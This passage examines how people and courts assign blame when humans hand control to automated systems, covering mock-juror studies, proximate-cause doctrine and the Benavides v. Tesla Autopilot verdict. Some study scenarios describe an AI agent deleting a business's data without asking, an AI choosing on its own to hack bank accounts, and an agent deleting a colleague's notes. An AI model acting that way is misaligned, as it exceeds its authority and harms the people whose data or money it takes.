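Adding the developer to the hacking story made a large difference. In one version, the developer has failed to evaluate the AI's safety properly, and Brown asks the AI only for money and goes out to buy groceries, leaving it unsupervised. The developer received 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. In another, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer has released the AI despite learning in tests that it could identify targets in the banking system and suggest ways to attack them. Brown received 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In both versions, the developer's mistake came before the AI's release, so it was further in time from the theft than anything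 Brown did. Participants still blamed the developer heavily, and in the second version they thought the developer could foresee the harm better than Brown could.

The developer's presence also seems to have reduced Brown's blame when he had asked only for money. His blame was 50 in the second experiment, which had no developer, and 36 here, even though this time he was also responsible for a lapse of supervision. The scales were separate, so participants could blame the developer without blaming Brown less. But the drop was barely significant (p = .044), and only the earlier story said that he wanted the money for a political campaign. In the first experiment, which mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer, his blame was 45, so the developer's real effect may be smaller than the 14-point drop suggests.

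The fifth experiment produced an even larger drop without adding a new wrongdoer. The researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the AI chose the means, blame for Brown fell to 28. The same difference over the campaign applies here, but it probably doesn't explain all of such a large fall. People apparently blamed the user less when the story named more parts of the machine. When Brown had ordered the hacking, dividing up the AI made no significant difference to how much people blamed him.

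Avery's finding that drivers got almost as much of the fault when the alternative was the company seems to conflict with this. The difference is probably due to what participants knew about the company. The hacking story states exactly what the developer did wrong. The introduction to the accident reports says that the company's AI had proved itself in testing and on real roads, and no report mentions a mistake by its engineers. So naming the company on the response scale isn't enough to shift much blame away from the driver. People also need some idea of what the company did, which early news about an accident may not include. After the crash in Tempe, for example, the NTSB took over a year and a half to publish its full account of Uber's decisions.

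#### What happens when nobody can blame the machine

A machine can't pay compensation or be a defendant, so jurors who fault it have to assign that fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom they choose. Each of 199 American mock jurors judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. In one, an AI agent deletes a business's data without asking anyone, after the man who manages the server has ignored two emails advising him to make backups. The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

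In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their cases. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often did not give its whole share to the company. The user, the victim or both ended up with a clearly larger share in 71 of the 97 judgements that had faulted the AI. One juror who did blame the company wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

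Much of this shift is just arithmetic, as the study recognises. Suppose a juror gives the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the AI drops out and the juror's view of the others stays the same, each of their shares has to grow in proportion:

40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 47 per cent for the company
35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 41 per cent for the user
10 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 12 per cent for the victim

The user's share has risen by 6 points, although the juror thinks no worse of the user than before. One juror gave almost exactly these answers. Another, who started from the same numbers, gave the company 30 per cent, the user 45 and the victim 25, which is a real shift away from the company. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for proportional growth, they found such shifts towards the user or the victim in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 per cent. This figure better measures how often jurors shifted blame to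 the humans when they could no longer blame the machine.

Of those 26 shifts in the experiment, 13 went to the user alone, 10 to the victim alone and 3 to both, so the user did not take on all of the shifted fault. The experiment had no version with a human in the AI's place, so we can't tell whether jurors would treat the fault of, say, an absent employee differently. Still, the arithmetic shows how a user's share of the fault can grow without any change in what people think the user did.

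### Would telling people about handoffs help?

If people blame operators because they underestimate how hard the job is, telling them how hard it is should reduce the blame. Avery tested this with 80 participants, who all read the bail story with the AI adviser. Half also read a summary of research on why people fail to catch a machine's mistakes. The average score was 38.3 without the summary, which again meant more fault for the judge, and 49.4 with it, which meant almost equal fault.

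However, besides explaining the research, the summary said that the design of such systems sets the human up for failure and that any judge was highly unlikely to have caught this mistake. That comes close to telling participants that the judge was not at fault. The result shows that people blame a person less when they learn that the person had little real chance of doing better, which fits the more lenient scores for drivers who had just taken over. It is weaker evidence about whether a general lesson on automation would change a jury's mind about a particular driver.

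The answers also varied more among those who read the summary. Avery suggests that some participants may have blamed the judge more after learning that people usually perform badly in this role, perhaps reasoning that a judge should know this and be more careful. The experiment had only forty people in each group and the result was barely significant (p = .04), so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it in court.

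### Blame without much control

Nguyen and colleagues contrast two earlier driving experiments whose results also conflict. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members had erred. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. Nguyen and colleagues think the answer depends on the comparison. People may plausibly blame the machine less when a human has also made a mistake, but these two results are not enough to establish that.

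Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, report from earlier studies that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. But they also cite experiments in which people blamed humans even when the automation limited the humans' ability to intervene. People have also assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

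Their survey suggests that a person's job can also matter. They asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not have to touch the wheel or the pedals. If it crashed on an ordinary trip, 21 would hold the crew primarily responsible, 8 the manufacturer and 5 the fire department. If it crashed on an emergency run, 19 would still choose the crew. The 18 people who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average.

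These respondents were people who might be in the crew themselves, so they had good reason to hold someone else responsible. Only a few of them commented on responsibility, and a survey of one station can't show what the public would think. But a sense of professional duty could plausibly explain their choice, since a crew is used to answering for whatever happens in its ambulance. That duty would be the same whether the crash came a minute or an hour after the crew switched the system on.

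## Does the law hold the nearest cause responsible?

Mock jurors and survey respondents decide for themselves how much nearness should count, but judges have rules about it. The main rule, proximate cause, takes its name from the Latin word for "nearest". A proximate cause is a but-for cause that courts treat as connected closely enough to the harm to carry liability. Courts long ago stopped using "proximate" to mean "nearest", although time and distance still play a small part in their decisions. Under the old meaning, an operator who had just pressed a button would often be the proximate cause of whatever followed.

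### How "proximate" stopped meaning "nearest"

Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and philosopher, wrote in a collection of legal maxims printed in 1630 that the law looks at the near cause and not the remote one. Gregory, in *Proximate Cause in Negligence*, quotes Bacon's reason: "It were infinite for the law to judge the causes of causes". This is a good reason for stopping somewhere, but a weaker one for stopping at the nearest cause, because a court can look back a few steps without looking back for ever.

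Bacon was probably not thinking of accidents. Kelley (1991), in *Proximate Cause in Negligence Law*, points out that Bacon's examples came mainly from land law, and that none was what we would now call a personal injury claim. Judges began to treat proximate cause as an important part of negligence law only in the mid-nineteenth century.

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), an English court decided against the idea that the last person to act must answer for the harm. Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small firework, into a covered market, where it landed on a stall. Someone picked it up and threw it across the market, and it landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who threw it on again. It hit Scott in the face and exploded, and he lost an eye. Ryal was closest to the injury in time, space and causal steps, but most of the judges held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice De Grey said that the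 two men in between had acted under "a compulsive necessity for their own safety", and that the blame fell on the first thrower.

Justice Blackstone disagreed. He thought both men had got rid of the squib carelessly, and that Scott should have brought this claim against Ryal, who gave it its final direction. But Scott had chosen a form of action that covered only direct injuries, and Blackstone thought he could probably have sued Shepherd using the form for indirect ones. So even the dissenting judge did not think the later throws cleared Shepherd. Kelley argues that De Grey called the injury direct because he had already judged Shepherd to be the only person at fault. If so, De Grey based his view of who directly caused the injury on his view of who was to blame.

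The number of causal steps between an act and a harm also depends on how finely we describe the events. In *Harrison v. Berkley* (1847), a South Carolina case that Kelley describes, the defendant had illegally sold liquor to an enslaved man, who passed out on a road and died of exposure. The slaveholder sued the seller and won. The court refused to limit liability to the next consequence of an act, because what counts as next depends on "the power of the microscope" one uses. Similarly, a newspaper would describe one step between Ana's handoff and the swerve, while a programmer might describe thousands.

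Some courts took nearness literally. In 1866 New York's highest court limited liability for a spreading fire to the first building it reached, a rule that every other American jurisdiction has rejected, according to *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023). In Victorian insurance cases, English judges looked for the last event before the loss. *Causation in Insurance Contract Law* explains that this was meant to give certainty and discourage arguments about which event had really caused the loss.

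A rule that holds the nearest cause responsible is easy to apply but can give silly results. In 1915 a German submarine torpedoed a British ship, which reached harbour and sank a few days later after a gale and repeated groundings. The insurance policy covered perils of the sea but not acts of war. If the last event counted, the insurers would have had to pay for a ship that was sinking because of a torpedo. The House of Lords held in 1918 that the torpedo was the proximate cause, because the test was how effective a cause was rather than how recent.

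### Three tests for the same crash

Once judges stopped relying on nearness, they needed another way to decide which but-for causes should lead to liability. The three best-known tests give different results if we change Ana's story slightly.

Suppose the manual tells drivers not to engage the system in heavy rain, because its cameras may miss a stopped car ahead. Ana engages it in heavy rain anyway. Eight seconds later the faulty update reacts to the road markings, and the car swerves and hits a cyclist, just as it would have on a dry day. If Ana had followed the manual, she would have been steering, so her carelessness is a but-for cause of the injury. Should she be liable?

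#### Directness

English courts once held careless people liable for all the direct consequences of what they did, even those no one could have foreseen. In the leading case, *Re Polemis* (1921), a worker dropped a heavy plank into a ship's hold, striking a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that some damage from a falling plank was foreseeable but a fire was not. The Court of Appeal still held the defendants liable for the loss of the ship.

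Ana would probably be liable under this test. Some harm was foreseeable when she engaged the system in the rain, and nobody acted between the handoff and the swerve. She had no way of knowing about the faulty update, but that would not help her.

#### Foreseeability

The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, rejected directness as the test of liability in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). Oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and drifted to a wharf where people were welding, where it later caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that they were liable only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen. The judges thought it unfair that someone who was slightly careless should pay for a disaster nobody could have expected.

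The result for Ana depends on how we describe the harm. A reasonable driver would foresee that using the system in heavy rain could injure someone in a collision, as it did the cyclist, but would not foresee a sudden swerve caused by a pattern of road markings. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about, so Ana would be liable. Kelley reports that even supporters of the test admit that "foreseeability" is elastic, and critics say that judges can stretch it to fit a decision they have made for other reasons.

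#### The risk that made the conduct wrongful

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts may choose to follow. Section 29 of the *Restatement Third of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the person's conduct wrongful. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

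Under this test, Ana would not be liable for hitting the cyclist. Engaging the system in the rain was careless because the cameras might miss a stopped car, and that risk had nothing to do with the swerve. If her car had instead hit a stopped car that the cameras missed, she would be liable. Faulty steering software is dangerous because it may make a car swerve, so the cyclist's injury came from the risk that would make careless testing by the manufacturer wrongful, even though its engineers did their work months earlier.

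The risk test also explains some decisions that courts once expressed in terms of nearness. Kelley describes an 1859 Massachusetts case in which a railway carelessly delayed a load of wool, and a flood then damaged the wool in a warehouse at its destination. The judges called the flood the proximate cause and the delay remote. The better explanation is that delay does not make wool more likely to be caught in a flood. Delaying apples in autumn, by contrast, exposes them to frost, and frost damage is one of the risks that make such a delay careless.

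In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009), the Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29. A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The lower court had dismissed the case, partly because it thought nobody could have foreseen this. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. Justice Hecht also warned that the phrase "proximate cause" confuses jurors, who may think it means there is only one cause, the one nearest in time or place. The phrase could therefore lead a jury to blame the nearest person, even though the rule does not require it.

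#### A modern defence of tracing back

Abrams thinks that lawyers have been too quick to treat proximate cause as a matter of policy that has little to do with causation. He defends something close to Bacon's maxim, in which a court works back from the injury and stops at the nearest cause unless it has a reason to go further. In his account, when one cause produces its effect through a second, the second is nearer. If someone leaves a knife on a desk and another person uses it to stab a third, the stabbing is a nearer cause of the wound than leaving the knife out.

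Abrams's definition is more careful than nearness in time, and it gives little support to people who would blame Ana for acting last. It doesn't depend on how many seconds passed between her handoff and the swerve. The handoff and the faulty update were independent and combined to produce the swerve, so neither seems clearly nearer than the other in Abrams's sense.

### Where time and distance still count

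The law still treats nearness as one consideration among several. The most famous statement of this view is a dissent in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case from 1928. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales on the platform fell on a passenger, Helen Palsgraf. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty over the parcel, because nobody could have foreseen that handling it roughly would put her in danger.

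Judge Andrews thought that the railway did owe Palsgraf a duty, so he had to consider how far its liability should extend. In his view, calling a cause "proximate" means that, for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point". He suggested that judges ask questions such as whether the act was a substantial factor in the result, whether too many other causes came in between, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result. He also asked whether the result was too remote in time and space. Palsgraf was on the same platform and the scales fell almost at once, so remoteness was no obstacle to her claim. Andrews did not treat this closeness as evidence that the guards had been careless.

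Section 433 of the *Restatement Second of Torts* (1965) similarly includes time among three considerations for deciding whether someone's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing harm. The first is how many other factors contributed and how much effect they had. The second is whether the person set in motion forces that were still active when the harm happened, or only created a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it. The third is "lapse of time".

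Time matters mainly as evidence of what else may have happened. According to the official comment on the section, many other things may contribute to a harm over a long period, and some of them may be impossible to prove, so the original carelessness may come to seem insignificant. But if it is clearly still a substantial factor, no lapse of time is enough on its own to prevent liability.

This explanation fits the decided cases better than any fixed time limit would. In *Alvarez v. Telemechanics, Inc* (2003), a New York Appellate Division case, a truck had backed into a column supporting a warehouse roof, and the roof fell on people working there about seven weeks later. The damaged column could still have been weakening the roof by then. The judges quoted the comment and refused to dismiss the claim against the truck's owner. In *Hale v. Brown* (2007), the Kansas Court of Appeals found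 a road accident too loosely connected to a second one only 35 minutes later. The first crash had not blocked the road and was no longer a danger in itself, and the second happened because police or ambulance staff nearby had distracted a driver.

A very long interval can count against liability. In *Firman v. Sacia*, a New York case from 1958, more than seven years passed between an accident and a child's later injury. The judge said the delay weighed against foreseeability and proximate cause but was not decisive by itself.

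Being close to an accident in time or space is not enough to make someone liable. In a 1996 Pennsylvania case, two drivers had apparently been racing. One of them, Ressel, then slowed down and drove lawfully, but the other overtook him illegally and hit an oncoming car. The injured driver sued both men. Judge Perezous dismissed the claim against Ressel and warned against the natural tendency to blame "those most closely connected in time or space with the accident". In the same opinion, however, he quoted an earlier judge's view that time and distance must cut off liability at some point, so distance can still help to excuse someone.

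Timing matters more when the injured person acts last. In most American states, people who carelessly make their own injuries worse, for example by ignoring a doctor's advice, cannot recover anything for the additional harm. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) describes a dispute at the American Law Institute over whether to replace this rule with one that divides responsibility. A motion to do so failed in 2022 by 33 votes to 36. Supporters of the existing rule argued that the victim's later choices are far from the accident in time and space, and that only the victim can influence what happens next. The second argument, which concerns control, is stronger, because a patient who could not have followed the doctor's advice would be just as near to the additional harm but would not have been careless.

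### The last clear chance

Under an older rule, a claimant's earlier carelessness did not matter if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the harm and carelessly failed to take it. Later lawyers drew this rule from *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which the owner of a donkey had tied its feet and left it to graze on a public road. A wagon, driven at a "smartish pace" according to the law report, hit and killed the donkey. Both the owner and the driver had been careless, but the owner won.

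Under the doctrine of contributory negligence, which applied at the time, claimants who were even slightly at fault for their own loss recovered nothing. The last clear chance doctrine allowed some of them to recover. Abraham and White report that lawyers first tried to justify the doctrine by saying that the last careless person was the real cause. This argument was weak, because the donkey would also have survived if its owner had kept it off the road. In 1908 the legal scholar Francis Bohlen concluded that the last clear chance rule rested on policy and an "arbitrary" idea of proximity.

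Comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage, removed the reason for the rule. If the donkey was worth £100 and a jury found its owner 40 per cent at fault and the driver 60 per cent, the owner would recover £60.

| Rule | What the owner recovers |
|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Nothing |
| Last clear chance | £100 |
| Comparative fault | £60 |

Under each of the older rules, one careless person bears the whole loss. Once juries could divide the loss, courts no longer needed an exception to protect careless claimants, and most American courts that have considered the question have dropped it. They did so even in states where a claimant who is more at fault than the defendant still recovers nothing. Abraham and White suggest this may be because, if the exception had survived only for those claimants, someone 60 per cent at fault might have recovered everything while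 someone 40 per cent at fault recovered only part.

Even when the last clear chance doctrine was in force, it held the last person to act responsible only if they had a real chance to avoid the harm and carelessly missed it. If the wagon's brakes had failed without warning, the driver would have been just as close to the donkey but had no clear chance to save it. An operator who gets control back a fifth of a second before a crash is in much the same position. The doctrine also decided only whether an injured person could recover from a careless defendant. It did not clear a manufacturer of responsibility to a third person just because an operator had acted later.

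### Direct and indirect causes in French criminal law

French criminal law still treats people differently according to how directly they caused a harm. Under Article 121-3 of the Penal Code, which covers unintentional offences such as involuntary manslaughter, a person who directly causes a death can be guilty because of ordinary carelessness. A person who causes it indirectly, by helping to create the situation that made it possible or by failing to take steps to prevent it, is guilty only if the fault was more serious.

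Prosecutors can prove this graver fault in two ways. They can show that the person broke a specific safety duty, set by statute or regulation, in a plainly deliberate way. Or they can show that the person committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk, and that the person could not have been unaware of that risk.

Parliament introduced the distinction in July 2000. Before then, people could be convicted for even slight carelessness that was indirectly connected to a death, and mayors and other public officials complained that they were being prosecuted for accidents in which they had played only a small part. The reform was largely a response to those complaints, but it covers all individuals, including company managers, doctors and teachers.

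This rule makes some sense, because a mayor who approves a playground usually knows less about the danger on a particular afternoon than the person supervising the children, and has less power to prevent an accident. But the rule also applies when the distant person knew more. Suppose a manager carelessly sets a rota that leaves drivers tired, and a bus driver looks away for a moment and hits someone. The driver can be guilty because of that moment's inattention, while the manager is guilty only if prosecutors prove the graver fault. This is close to a moral crumple zone written into law, although Parliament meant to protect people at a distance, not to add to the blame on those nearby.

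The rule protects only human beings, so a company can be guilty of ordinary carelessness even if it caused a death indirectly. This is why the courts could convict Airbus and Air France without finding the more serious fault. The rule also applies only to criminal guilt. The same reform allowed victims to seek compensation in the civil courts even when a criminal court had found no criminal carelessness.

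The article doesn't define a direct cause. Guidance from the justice ministry in 2000 described it as someone who strikes the victim, or who starts or controls the movement of the object that does. This test depends on physical involvement and sets no limit in seconds or metres. It applies more clearly to a driver who is steering than to one who has handed over control. The car was already moving when Ana pressed the button, and the software was steering when the car swerved, so she could argue that she was only an indirect cause.

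### How these rules would treat Ana and Ben

In the original example, neither Ana nor Ben was careless, so a negligence claim against either would fail before a court had to consider proximate cause. If a victim had died, a French prosecution for involuntary manslaughter would fail for the same reason.

The two cases are more alike if both drivers ignored the manual and it was still raining heavily when Ben's car swerved three hours later. Both drivers would probably be liable under the directness test, since nobody else did anything between either handoff and the swerve that followed. Foreseeability and the risk test also give the same result for both, because they knew the same things and took the same kind of risk. The guidance on direct causes in French law does not distinguish them either, since each started the system in the same way and neither was steering when it failed.

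Section 433 mentions lapse of time, but that probably would not help Ben. His handoff was still having an effect when the car swerved, much as the damaged column was still part of the warehouse seven weeks after the truck hit it. Very little else had contributed in the meantime.

The last clear chance doctrine did not govern claims by an innocent third person, but the idea behind it would count against Ben, if against either of them, because he had far longer than Ana to notice that it was still raining and take back the wheel.

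A court could treat the interval itself as a reason to distinguish Ana from Ben only under Andrews's question about remoteness. Three hours on a motorway could put Ben a few hundred kilometres from where he handed over control, and a judge might think that far enough to limit his liability. Ana could not make that argument, but her interval of 8 seconds would not make her more careless than Ben.

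## When does a later act cut off responsibility for an earlier one?

If someone else acts between a careless person's conduct and the harm, a court may hold that the careless person is no longer legally responsible, even though their carelessness is still a but-for cause of the harm. Lawyers call the later act an intervening act (*novus actus interveniens*) and say that it breaks the chain of causation.

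Most later acts do not cut off responsibility for an earlier one. When one does, the result can look like a rule in favour of blaming the nearest person, because whoever intervenes is nearer to the harm than whoever acted first. But courts mainly ask what the later person knew, how freely that person chose, and whether the first person should have expected the later act.

Either party to a handoff can try to use the doctrine. A user who gave a software agent a task might argue that the agent's own action came between the handoff and the harm. A manufacturer whose system was steering a car might say the same about the driver's failure to watch the road.

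### Free, deliberate and informed acts

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, gives the best-known account of which acts break the chain of causation. They thought judges mostly follow distinctions people already make in ordinary life, including the preference for explaining a harm by a voluntary human act.

On their account, another person's later act cuts off the first person's responsibility if it is free, deliberate and informed. The second person must not have acted under a threat, in an emergency or out of duty, must have meant to cause the harm, and must have known the relevant facts. If any of these conditions is not met, the first person usually remains responsible. The exception is a freak coincidence, such as a falling tree killing an injured man on his way to hospital.

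In the English case *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and soon died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because Bosque was an adult who knew what the syringe contained and chose to use it. Kennedy's act was close to the death in time and space, but the one step between them was Bosque's free choice.

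A hurried response to danger does not cut off responsibility for creating the danger. In *Jones v Boyce* (1816), a rein broke on a stagecoach and a horse became unmanageable. A passenger jumped off and broke his leg. The coach did not overturn, so he would have been safe if he had stayed in his seat. Lord Ellenborough told the jury that the coach's owner was liable if his carelessness over the rein had forced the passenger to choose between two dangers, and if jumping was a reasonable choice at the time. The jury found for the passenger, even though his own jump was the last act before the injury.

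A driver who gets control back a second before a crash and swerves the wrong way is in much the same position as that passenger. If a defect caused the emergency, the manufacturer could not easily argue that the swerve was an intervening act. The less time the driver had, the weaker that argument would be, even though the swerve would also be closer in time to the harm.

Some people have a duty to guard against what the later person does. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole some jewellery. Nobody had forced or misled the thief, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré would say that the decorator did not cause the theft but carelessly provided an opportunity for it, and that the law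 sometimes holds people responsible for that too.

### Do judges decide first and explain afterwards?

Critics have long suspected that judges first decide who ought to be responsible, and only then say whether the chain of causation broke. In the 1920s the American legal realists Henry Edgerton and Leon Green argued that talk of causes often concealed judgements about justice and policy. Kelley's reading of *Scott v Shepherd*, in which the judge's view of who was at fault came first, raises the same suspicion.

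Kennedy's case gives the critics some support. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction twice before the House of Lords quashed it, though nobody disputed that Bosque had injected himself. In 2005 the Court of Appeal reasoned that the two men had administered the drug together, which avoided the question of whether Bosque's choice cut off Kennedy's responsibility. Experiments also suggest that people can assign blame before they judge causation. In one, most participants named Zoe as the sole cause of the email after she had broken an unrelated rule.

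Hart and Honoré replied that people draw the same distinctions when nobody's liability is at stake. A historian explaining why a barn burned down, for example, will treat an arsonist differently from a gust of wind. Their test also leaves judges less freedom than the critics suggest, because a court can find out, before it decides whom to punish, whether Bosque knew what was in the syringe and whether anyone had threatened him.

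Value judgments do affect borderline cases, such as how much pressure makes a choice unfree. The House of Lords openly relied on the value judgment that the law should treat informed adults as able to make their own decisions. The critics are probably right that judges do more than trace causes, but that doesn't mean judges could justify any answer they liked. Neither side gives much weight to how many seconds separate the two acts.

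### Can the machine's act relieve the person who handed over control?

Hart and Honoré's rule is about human acts, and a machine is not a responsible agent in law. Even if a machine's behaviour looks like a choice, a court has no reason to treat it as a free, deliberate and informed act that relieves the user of responsibility. The behaviour is more like that of an animal: a farmer who carelessly leaves a gate open cannot escape liability on the ground that the cow chose to walk onto the road.

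A machine might do something so strange that no reasonable user would have guarded against it. The user could then have a defence, but it would rest on how unforeseeable the event was, not on the machine's independence.

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has limited the defences available in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by artificial intelligence. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers users as well as companies, so it can apply to the person who handed over control.

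The statute bars only that argument. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's fault. Suppose a professor asks an agent to renumber pages in a shared folder, and it deletes a colleague's lecture notes. If the colleague sues in California, the professor cannot argue that the agent did it on its own. But the professor can argue that nobody would have expected this from such a simple task, or that the company that made the agent tested it badly. Those arguments would be much less convincing if the professor had ignored a warning that the agent sometimes deletes files.

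Ana could not defend herself in a California court by saying that the car swerved on its own. She would not need that defense, because she was not careless when she handed over control. A court can refuse to treat the machine as an intervening agent without making the user liable for everything it does.

The rule may seem arbitrary as automated agents get better at choosing how to do a job. In the hacking experiments, participants who read that an AI had decided on its own to steal from bank accounts blamed it much more than they blamed the man who had asked it for money. If a human assistant had made the same decision, Hart and Honoré's test would probably clear the man, and it is not clear why it should matter that the assistant was software.

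One answer is that when a human act breaks the chain of causation, the victim can usually turn to the person who broke it. If a machine's act could break the chain, the victim might have nobody to turn to, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. This is an argument about who should answer for a harm. The legal realists said that causal language usually conceals such arguments, but in Assembly Bill 316, at least, the legislature made the choice openly.

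### Can the operator's lapse relieve the manufacturer?

The doctrine is more likely to help manufacturers, because the operator who comes between them and the harm is human. Tesla relied on this argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee sped up to 62 by pressing the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was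 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

It is hard to say who was in control, because McGee had taken over the speed by pressing the accelerator while the software kept steering. The two sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, but disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off its speed control and the emergency braking. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot aborted and showed a visual alert. At 62 miles per hour, the car was then about 46 metres from the crash, and the average driver takes longer than 1.65 seconds to respond.

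But McGee had an earlier chance to avoid the crash. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at his speed. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. No one disputed that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash.

#### The 23 lockouts

Autopilot locks out a driver who ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had locked him out 23 times. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. The car had locked him out once on the journey that ended in the crash, and he was one warning away from another lockout when he hit the Tahoe.

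This history counts against both McGee and Tesla. McGee had received far more reminders than most drivers that he was not paying enough attention. But Tesla had recorded his misuse of the system and did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of it, so it could hardly argue that his looking away from the road was unforeseeable.

#### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla asked the court to decide the main claims without a trial, arguing that McGee was the sole proximate cause. He had admitted he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Tesla pointed out that drivers without Autopilot also dropped phones and ran that stop sign. One of the victims' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculation to say McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car.

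The victims' lawyers answered that Tesla had a duty to guard against foreseeable carelessness. In their view, McGee's conduct could relieve Tesla of responsibility without a jury's verdict only if his reliance on Autopilot was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". They argued that his reliance was predictable, because people pay less attention when a system does most of the driving. Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on two-lane country roads, though its own manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.

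On 26 June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the sole cause. She wrote that a harm can have several proximate causes, and that McGee's admission that he had failed to drive safely did not necessarily mean that "he alone is responsible". She gave particular weight to his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The victims' lawyers had also produced evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. If Tesla had reduced that danger, he would likely have been paying more attention.

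Bloom decided only that a jury could reasonably find that a defect was a substantial factor in the crash, which does not establish that Autopilot caused it. At that stage a judge must draw reasonable inferences in favour of the side that wants a trial. Bloom acknowledged that no design change could have guaranteed that McGee would leave his phone alone.

#### How McGee's lapse fits Hart and Honoré's test

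Nobody forced McGee to press the accelerator or reach for his phone, so he acted freely. He did both on purpose, but he did not mean to hit anyone. It is harder to say how well informed he was. He knew that the car would not stop for stop signs, but he testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. He told the jury that he had "trusted the technology too much" (Fortune, 2025).

On this account, the driver's lapse was careless but not the kind of act that breaks the chain of causation. If he had instead driven into the Tahoe on purpose, at the same speed and from the same distance, Tesla would almost certainly have escaped liability, although he would have been no closer to the harm in time, space or causal steps. If he had hit the Tahoe while swerving to avoid a child, hardly anyone would have called the swerve a new cause.

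Tesla came closest to Hart and Honoré's test when it argued that McGee had intentionally misused the car. It cited *DZE Corp. v. Vickers*, a 2020 Florida decision about a driver who crashed after smoking synthetic marijuana. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the driver had intentionally misused the product. McGee's speeding was intentional too. But the comparison is weak if he really believed the system would protect him when he took his eyes off the road, because someone who smokes a drug and then drives has deliberately made himself unfit to drive.

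Besides showing that McGee's lapse was foreseeable, the victims had to show that Autopilot was defective and that the defect made a difference. Every car maker knows that some drivers use their phones, but the maker of an ordinary car doesn't have to pay whenever one of them crashes. Cummings said that under the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall, McGee would probably have lost access to Autopilot that day. We can't be sure that losing the system he was relying on would have kept his hand off the phone. The case against Air France had a similar gap in its proof of causation.

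#### The jury divides the fault

Before the trial, Tesla said that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it, according to Fortune (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that in August 2025 the jury found both a defect in Autopilot and the negligence of the driver, McGee, to be legal causes of the harm. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

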